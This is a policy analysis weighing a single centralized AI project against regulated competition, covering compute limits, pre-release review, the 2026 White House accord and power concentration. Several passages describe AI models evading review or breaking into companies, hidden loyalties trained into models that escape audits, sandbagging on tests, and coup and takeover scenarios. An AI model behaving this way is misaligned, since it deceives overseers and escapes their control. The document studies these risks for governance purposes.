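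Regulators could also limit computing power, which is easier to measure than risk. If one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^27 operations, the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty, would take about 116 days on 100,000 such chips. Inspectors who counted the chips and checked every month how their owner was using them would have several chances to notice the run. But if better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach the same ability two years later in 13 days on the same chips, so the limit would have to keep falling.

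Finally, a single decision point could lift the unilateralist's curse by deciding for every developer at once.

These parts would answer the surviving arguments for a single project as follows:

| Argument for a single project | Part that would meet it | What would have to work |
|---|---|---|
| Competing developers cut safety | A common rule on testing, backed by audits and liability | The rule covers every serious rival, and auditors notice cheating |
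| More developers mean more chances of misaligned AI | Safety cases judged by outsiders | Reviewers find faults that the developer missed |
| Any one developer can release a dangerous model | A single decision point | Its authority reaches published weights and foreign developers |
| A single project could slow down at a dangerous point | Verified limits on computing power | Inspectors can measure use, and governments set the limit low enough |
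| Society needs time to prepare for biological threats | A temporary hold on certain models | Nobody outside the rule trains an equivalent model first |
| One project could pool computing power and talent | Shared safety research and evaluators who work inside several companies | Companies reveal enough to help one another |

The answer about slowing down has the best theoretical support, since a common rule lowers the risk in Gan's model as much as a single project would. The answer about pooling is the least complete, because companies can share research results but would still pay for separate training runs. A government could also add a cautious public developer, which makes private firms more careful in one of the race models.

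### Reviewing models before anyone uses them

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes how a federal regime might regulate an imaginary AI company called Unicorn. Unicorn wouldn't need a license to train models, but government examiners would review its conduct. Separately, outsiders would have to validate Unicorn's own test results for each new frontier model twice, once before the company used the model internally and again before it released it. The process would begin 45 days before the planned internal use.

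Reviewing internal use is the most valuable feature, because a developer can lose control of a model that it never releases. The review would also slow Unicorn down. If the company finished a better model every 90 days and had to wait 45 days to use each one, it would spend half its time working with the older model. The 45-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested, but it would bind every developer.

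A review of finished models can come too late. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during testing, which has to happen before reviewers can validate the results. The regime would therefore need separate rules for test environments. It would also need a better standard than "the tests went well", and a safety case could supply one.

Nobody knows how much such a regime would lower the risk of losing control, but we can see what the answer depends on. Suppose, as before, that each developer has an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned model. If reviewers catch 80% of those models before use, each developer's chance of putting one to work falls to 1%. The total risk would be:

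| Arrangement | No outside review | Reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, nobody can contain a failure | 23% | 4.9% |
| Five developers, peers contain 90% of failures | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Single project, nobody can contain a failure | 5% | 1% |

Review makes competition safer, but it lowers the risk from a single project by roughly the same proportion, so it doesn't change which arrangement is safest. Five reviewed developers are about as safe as one unreviewed project, even when nobody can contain a failure. If the single project is also reviewed, it is safer than the five unless they can contain most of each other's failures.

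The 0.5% is probably too optimistic. It rests on the assumption that a model that fools the reviewers is no more likely than any other to fool the rival AI systems that have to contain it, but a model that is good at hiding its aims might fool both.

Regulated competition can also keep reviewers independent of developers. Reviewers of five private companies can work for the government or for an institute it funds. If the government owns the only project, its reviewers and developers answer to the same people, who may badly want the next model.

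### One builder and many sellers

A different design keeps a single builder but takes away most of its business. Developers first pre-train a language model, which teaches it general patterns and requires enormous amounts of data and computing power. They then post-train it to be a useful assistant or agent.

Under this design, one project would do all the frontier pre-training in the West and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could do only the post-training those jobs required, including making AI agents for its own research. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products, sell access and check the safety of each use. The project couldn't sell services, charge monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying. Forethought suggests a similar division, in which many companies fine-tune a central project's models and compete to sell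 access to them.

The design addresses several of the arguments. Western developers could no longer race to pre-train a larger model. One body would decide whether a new base model was safe enough to share, and nobody would pay for duplicate pre-training runs. A hospital could still choose among suppliers, and defenders would have access to good AI as long as the project released its models promptly.

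But every supplier would sell a version of the same model, so twenty suppliers would protect less against correlated failure than three companies that each train their own model.

A race would probably also continue into post-training. The companies would have strong reasons to make the shared model more capable at that stage, and those improvements could be dangerous too. OpenAI's first reasoning model gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss such gains, so the companies would need supervision too.

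The design also lets the project build AI agents to speed up its own research, and the worst loss of control could begin there. Banning the project from selling services such as travel assistants does not address that risk. The restrictions also might not last. Forethought points out that limits on a single project depend on policy, while companies with rivals have to sell good products to survive. A government could quickly lift the ban on selling services, but recreating the missing competitors would take years.

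This arrangement is therefore a useful compromise if the main fear is a race to build bigger models. It does less for someone who wants independent systems that can check one another.

### What the White House accord binds

The United States has some of these parts already, mostly in voluntary form. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its content. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

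- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. A company that screens its models for biological risk with an easy test, and runs that test faithfully, could pass the audit while missing most of the danger. The accord does not require a safety case that outsiders can reject.

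The companies' own standards don't fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the published safety policies of twelve developers a median score of about 18%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept them, and an auditor would have the same trouble.

The accord also has no penalty for breaking it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The accord sets no limit on training, release or speed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised earlier the same day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and that the companies were already doing some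 of what they signed up to.

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company should have an internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Each should also have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a board committee meeting, by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

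The internal layers may not be enough. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A monitoring team can help only if executives can't overrule it, and under the accord executives answer only to their own company's directors.

The accord still has some value as an early form of a common rule. Six competitors have accepted the same duties on the same dates, so none falls behind the others by complying, and according to the text, it may "make sense to codify these steps". Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But neither Amazon, which released the best American open model in December, nor any Chinese developer has signed it.

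### American review before release

The closest thing to a single decision point in the United States grew out of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, then design a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. Under section 3(c), the order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. The same article argues that a mandatory regime would first need a benchmark able to show when a model has become dangerous.

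Just Security, a law and policy forum, adds that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed a permit system this way without a statute to support it.

Ten days later, the government showed it could block a model anyway. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the government relented nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. The paper argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable AI was available elsewhere.

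Export law was poorly suited to this. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains that the department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump officials had rescinded in 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted on a report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), with no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger, and calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system.

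Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework was complete by early August, but that the White House wouldn't reveal what it contained or who had seen it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Two months after the framework's completion, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether companies that used it could also share models with foreign governments. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only", which seems fair, since any company that declines a review has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

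| Text | Whom it binds | To do what | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Federal agencies | Build a benchmark and design a voluntary review | No penalty for companies |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | One company | Cut off foreign nationals from two models | Export-control law applied until the government withdrew the order |
| Framework, August | Unclear, because it is unpublished | Let the government review some models before release | Officially nothing |
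| Accord, September 29 | Six companies, morally | Monitor, audit and report internally | No penalty |

The June episode is decent evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within days without owning its developer, but not that it can tell which models to stop. None of these texts limits how fast developers progress, so the United States has very little in place that would address the argument for slowing down.

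### Whether strict regulation is centralization

Regulation strict enough to replace a single project might seem to be another form of centralization. If one agency can forbid any model, set the pace of development for every company and inspect every data center, it may hardly matter which companies build the models.

The objection is right about the word, since a single decision point is a form of centralization. But it is a mistake to infer that regulated competition has the same effects as a single project. Three kinds of power are involved, and different people can hold them:

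| Arrangement | Who builds | Who approves | Who sells or adapts the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| National single project | The project | The government that sponsors it | The project, or whoever it chooses |
| Pre-training project | The project | The project or a regulator | Many companies |
| Regulated competition | Several developers | One regulator | Those developers and their customers |

Unlike a single project that tells everyone else to stop, a regulator that refuses to approve a model doesn't end up with a better model of its own. If the regulator makes a bad decision, several companies have the expertise and money to challenge it in court, and their engineers can explain publicly what the regulator got wrong. When a single project both builds and approves its models, most of the people who could expose a bad decision work for the project.

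A single project needs the same intrusive enforcement as a common limit on computing power. To remain the only project, it has to stop everyone else from training a frontier model, which means finding chips, inspecting data centers and punishing violators. Someone who considers these powers intolerable has a reason to reject both arrangements.

Still, a government could abuse the power to approve. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The June letter makes this warning credible. Because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, Transformer couldn't tell whether it was acting on safety grounds or trying to hurt a company it disliked. A law could reduce the danger by setting clear standards for refusal, requiring prompt decisions, allowing appeals to a court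 and making the government prove its case. The current American arrangement has no public standard that a company could hold the government to.

The separation between building and approving can also break down if rules become too detailed. If a regulator approved only one training method, for example, five companies would be little more than five branches of the same project. A regulator can avoid this by specifying what developers must demonstrate but not how, which is one advantage of safety cases over a fixed list of techniques.

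### Slow or captured regulators

Regulators may not understand what they are approving, or may come to serve the companies they oversee. There is some evidence for both worries. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework and found that it specified federal preemption, which would free companies from existing state laws, in much more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessment institutions that new rules would need to work.

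The secrecy of the American framework makes capture easier. The government reviewed it at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, and smaller developers were unhappy to be left guessing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Under the accord, companies also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client that can replace them.

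Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. Regulators could publish the thresholds while keeping dangerous test questions secret. They could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund. They wouldn't have to start from nothing, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024.

Competition also lets regulators compare companies' safety practices, which they could not do with a single project. In the comparison of safety policies, a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. If a company says a precaution is impossible, a regulator can therefore point to a competitor that already takes it.

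Delay is harder to fix. Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considers an earlier set of proposals "rendered obsolete" by technological progress. A rule that names particular tests could be out of date by the time it takes effect. A law could instead create a body that can revise its own standards, which would be faster but would give more discretion to the people critics already distrust. A single project would also need overseers who understand its work, so this difficulty doesn't clearly favor one.

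### Developers outside the rule

National rules don't bind developers abroad. If American regulation delays a model by 45 days and a Chinese company releases a similar one in the meantime, the delay may have achieved little.

Governments have some influence beyond their borders, since they can refuse to sell chips or forbid domestic companies to host a foreign model. But Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that controls on open models work only at the right chokepoints. A regulator would have to act before a model is published, and a foreign developer is beyond its reach at that stage.

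A national project would have the same problem as release decisions. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, states that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. The declaration is a statement of principle, and the United States has limited enthusiasm for cooperating with China, its main rival. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything, "because we're leading", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

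A shared limit on computing power would require less trust than building AI jointly with China, but both countries would have to accept inspections, and neither has agreed to any.

### When a single project would do better

A single project would still be safer if rivals were bad at containing one another's failures. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of misaligned models, but rivals can contain only half of the rest. Five developers then face a risk of about 2.5%, compared with 1% for a single reviewed project that nobody can contain. Better review lowers both risks, but the single project remains safer. In a defense-favoring world, rivals should usually be able to contain far more than half of these failures. The exception is a system that stays inside its developer and quietly takes over the research.

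Speed could also favor a single project. If AI research accelerated so much that a model changed substantially within a week, a 45-day review would be out of date before it ended. The director of a single project could halt the work the same afternoon, but only if the director wanted to stop. Regulators could have emergency powers too, and the June letter took effect quickly, but they would first have to learn what was happening inside several companies.

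Some safety knowledge may be too dangerous to share with competitors. Suppose a team discovers why a cheap new training method produces deceptive models. To warn its competitors, it would have to reveal the method, and one of them might use it. A single project could warn everyone on its staff who needed to know without revealing the method to a rival. A trusted government institute could pass on a vaguer warning to competing developers, but they might ignore advice given without reasons.

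The last case is political, because a president might be able to create a national project faster than Congress could pass a licensing law, especially if existing emergency powers extend as far as some lawyers think. If the dangerous period were only months away, an imperfect project might be better than an excellent regulator that arrived too late. But a project assembled so quickly would probably start without independent reviewers, and its creators would have little time to decide who could order it to stop.

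## What a single project costs when defense is strong

A government that creates a single project in a hurry might later find that nobody can stop it. Strong defense protects people from attackers, but the people running the project could gain power over everyone else without attacking anyone, because they would already control the only source of the most advanced AI.

### How a single project concentrates power

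In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe several ways this could happen. One is the loss of rivals with the skill and motive to expose abuse. If one of five companies trained a model to give advice that favored its owner, the other four would have engineers who could show this and a commercial reason to publish it.

Everyone else would also have less access to advanced AI. Competitors sell better products sooner and at lower prices because they would otherwise lose customers. Suppose it costs $10 a month to serve each user, and that 100 million people would use the product if it were free, with a million dropping out for every dollar added to the monthly price. Competition would push the price toward $10, at which 90 million people would subscribe. A profit-maximizing monopolist would charge $55, and only 45 million would subscribe. A government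 project might charge less, or it might not sell its best models at all.

A reader of Forethought's note objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. The reply was that the worry is a massive imbalance of power between people with access and people without it, which could have long-term effects. For example, a political party with far better AI than its opponents might need only one election cycle to change the rules in its favor.

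A single project would also be closer to the government. There is only one president, so the fewer AI developers there are, the more closely each will work with the White House. The project would gain the state's resources, and neither would be well placed to check the other. Having several companies is an imperfect safeguard. If four refused to work with a president, he or she could still hire the fifth, but the four would still be selling comparable AI to everybody else.

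None of these changes involves an attack, so strong defense does nothing to prevent them.

### Hidden loyalties and coups

A single project would also make it easier to hide a loyalty in an AI system, so that it advances the interests of one person or group without its users knowing. According to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that escape black-box audits, in which testers see only a model's outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither example is evidence that anyone has used a hidden loyalty to gain power.

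Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how someone could use AI to seize power. In one scenario, the US government puts all frontier AI development under a single director. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later model. Outside testers can't find it because the project's abilities are far ahead of theirs. The military installs the models in its drones and tanks, and the director eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

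Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but AI soldiers might not. Whoever controls them may not need the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power. The government could use one company's AI to watch another's if there were several developers, but with a single project, auditors might have to rely on AI that shares the loyalty they are trying to detect.

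Strong defense would stop some kinds of coup but not others:

| Route to a coup | Would strong defense stop it? |
|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to seize power, and it obeys | No, because nobody has to break in |
| Military AI is secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command | Only if auditors find the loyalty first |
| Someone hacks the military's AI systems | Usually, if the military has AI comparable to the hacker's |
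| Someone secretly builds a private robot army | Perhaps, if others notice in time |
| An elected leader uses superior AI to win elections and remove legal limits | No |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI able to give one country a decisive military advantage over others would give the few people controlling it a similar advantage over their own country. In a defense-favoring world, those people may keep their advantage at home even though the country loses its advantage abroad. A country's power stations could be secure against every foreign hacker and still depend on whoever controls the AI that protects them. Strong defense might even help a dictator stay in power, since weapons that keep out invaders could also hold off rebels.

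### Power without outside pressure

Running a single project might corrupt people who didn't start out wanting to abuse their position. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares the first project to reach AGI to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts whoever tries to use it for good. The essay is deliberately one-sided and doesn't claim that a single project is always the worst option.

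In its account of corruption, most people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power escapes these pressures, and their subordinates stop telling them bad news. People willing to do unethical things for power may also be more likely to get it.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks a project able to take over the world would be illegitimate even if it treated everyone well, because everyone else would live at its mercy. That objection is much weaker if defense keeps pace, since the project couldn't override other countries. Strong defense does less to weaken the point about corruption, because a director who can't conquer anyone may still run the only supplier of something everyone needs, and few customers will want to offend him.

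Three projects could punish one another for bad behavior and compete to sell their services, unless they colluded.

### How a monopoly could end a defense-favoring world

A single project could also weaken the defenses that made it seem less dangerous:

Premise 1: Defense keeps pace only where defenders have AI comparable to the attackers'.

Premise 2: A single project is the only source of the most advanced AI.

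Premise 3: The project can keep its best systems to itself, and often has reasons to.

Premise 4: Somebody with those systems may attack, or may lose control of one that does.

Conclusion: A single project can end the defense-favoring world for everyone outside it.

Premise 1 is part of the definition of a defense-favoring world used here. Premise 2 is true by definition unless a foreign rival has its own project. Premise 3 is plausible because a single project can withhold a model without losing customers to a competitor, and can always cite the risk of theft or misuse as a reason.

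Premise 4 narrows the argument. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals as well as hospitals, so a hospital with last year's AI may be no worse off against a criminal who also has last year's AI. The danger comes from whoever has the new model, which could be the project's leaders, the government behind them, or a thief. It could also come from the model itself if it is misaligned, or from a foreign state whose own project has caught up. With a foreign rival, American hospitals could be a year behind Chinese hackers even though the United States had AI as good as China's.

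Defenders can end up waiting for access, as Europe recently did. In July 2026 the EU was proposing an AI cybersecurity plan while still depending on American models (Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026). Its cybersecurity agency began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 that September, after negotiations over the model, which only a limited number of approved users had received (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The delay was three months (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The American order that had shut down Mythos 5 in June also alarmed Europeans. In the Czech article *Zákaz Mythosu je dalším „proplesknutím“ Evropy*, Sedlák took it as further proof that Washington can cut Europe off from American technology at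 any time.

All this happened while several companies were competing, so defenders can be left waiting even without a monopoly. But Europeans could at least look for another supplier, as Hugging Face did when it used a Chinese model to investigate its breach. With a single Western project, they might have no other Western supplier of comparable AI.

Strong defense removes one reason for withholding models, because releasing them is less dangerous when hospitals can cope with the attacks that follow. Sharing models can in turn strengthen defense. But if the project withholds a model, defenses elsewhere fall behind, and their weakness becomes a reason to withhold the next one.

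### Whether a duty to share would help

A law requiring the project to share its models could weaken Premise 3. The law could adapt Forethought's proposal that a leader sell models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) used to train its best model. Or it could require the project to sell every model within three months.

These rules have very different effects if AI research speeds up:

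| Time for effective computing power to grow tenfold | Outsiders' delay under the one-tenth rule | Outsiders' disadvantage under the three-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 months | 1.8 times less |
| Three months | 3 months | 10 times less |
| One month | 1 month | 1,000 times less |

The one-tenth rule leaves defenders a year behind at the slowest pace, which is longer than either side in the earlier dispute about a six-month lag would call safe. The three-month rule leaves them hopelessly outmatched at the fastest pace. A law could require the project to share each model under whichever rule applies first.

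The law would be hard to enforce because outsiders might not know how good the project's best model was. Forethought's coup report points out that insiders could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. When companies compete, a customer who suspects one of holding back can compare its product with a rival's.

A project that shares its models by hosting them can cut customers off in a crisis, when they need the models most. Giving customers the weights would avoid that, but any hidden loyalty in the models would spread with every copy.

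The project should not share everything, either. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends distributing powerful AI among several groups as a check on any one of them, but notes that wide distribution also has risks. The coup report proposes sharing hacking ability first with people who secure critical systems, keeping weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies, and sharing ordinary strategic advice widely.

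A duty to share would therefore answer most of the argument if someone outside the project could enforce it, but enforcement becomes harder as the project becomes more powerful.

### Safeguards inside the project

Supporters of a single project could reply that it can include safeguards against abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block decisions such as training a new model. Staff could raise safety concerns through a dissent channel that had to resolve them, and someone else would present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. A separate team would plan for emergencies, including an internal power grab.

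Urgent warnings would need to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to threats. In its first year, it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would be useful if an AI escaped, but less so if the president were abusing the project.

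The coup report also proposes that several people review all the code used to build a model, and that the project store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that others can detect tampering. Courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries would oversee the work.

A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but they would still help. The coup report argues that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so making it difficult might prevent most attempts. But armies can't follow the report's recommendation to buy AI from several independent developers if there is only one developer.

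### When several developers concentrate power

Having several developers doesn't guarantee that power stays spread out. According to the coup report, there is a serious risk that a company executive or senior official could seize power even if several companies had similar AI. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that used it for surveillance. This is one expert's example, not a finding of the study.

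Competition could even make hidden loyalties easier to install. Forethought notes that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify moving fast without proper checks. A single project with no deadline could take the time to have every model inspected.

Centralizing could also spread power more evenly between countries if American companies would otherwise get far enough ahead to dominate the world. A slow, bureaucratic project might let China keep up. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

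### Weighing power against loss of control

Someone who thinks AI is very likely to escape human control might accept all these drawbacks. Suppose a single project would halve that risk. If the risk started at 40%, centralizing would reduce it by 20 percentage points, which could easily outweigh a 5-point increase in the risk of permanent dictatorship. If it started at 8%, centralizing would reduce it by only 4 points, and the added risk of dictatorship would outweigh that if both outcomes were equally bad. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which partly explains their doubts about centralizing.

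Strong defense would shrink that saving, except for losses of control inside a developer, because rivals could contain many of the systems that escaped.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the coup report, argues that attempting a coup with AI would also make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. The plotter would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and could hardly ask other people to supervise it. If so, some of the risk of a coup should be added to the risk of losing control when comparing a single project with several.

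### Forethought's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralizing Western AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They doubt that it would do much to prevent an AI takeover, since China would probably speed up in response and regulation could restrain Western companies. They also haven't seen safeguards that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

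They list several things that could change their minds, and strong defense affects some of them:

| What could make centralizing look better | How strong defense affects it |
|---|---|
| Only a single project could protect its weights | Matters less, because thieves can do less harm |
| Regulation can't stop Western companies from racing | Still matters, though losing a race is less frightening |
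| China wouldn't speed up much in response | Matters less, because a smaller lead is tolerable |
| A single project could have reliable safeguards and share its AI | Matters more, because defenders outside depend on its AI |
| AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons is a much larger risk than concentrated power | Weaker for weapons, but not for loss of control inside a developer |
| A good single project is achievable, or good regulation of several isn't | Little changed |
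| Centralization is inevitable | Little changed |

The mostly voluntary American rules of 2026 make regulation look somewhat less promising than it did when Hadshar and Davidson updated their note in March 2025. But they point out that a good single project and good regulation would both depend heavily on the US government doing its job well. If the government can't write clear rules for five companies, it may not be able to run a single project safely either.

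They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. In a later comment, one of them said they had grown more worried about races but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. A second project would preserve an independent source of AI and could expose the first, though two projects could collude more easily than six.
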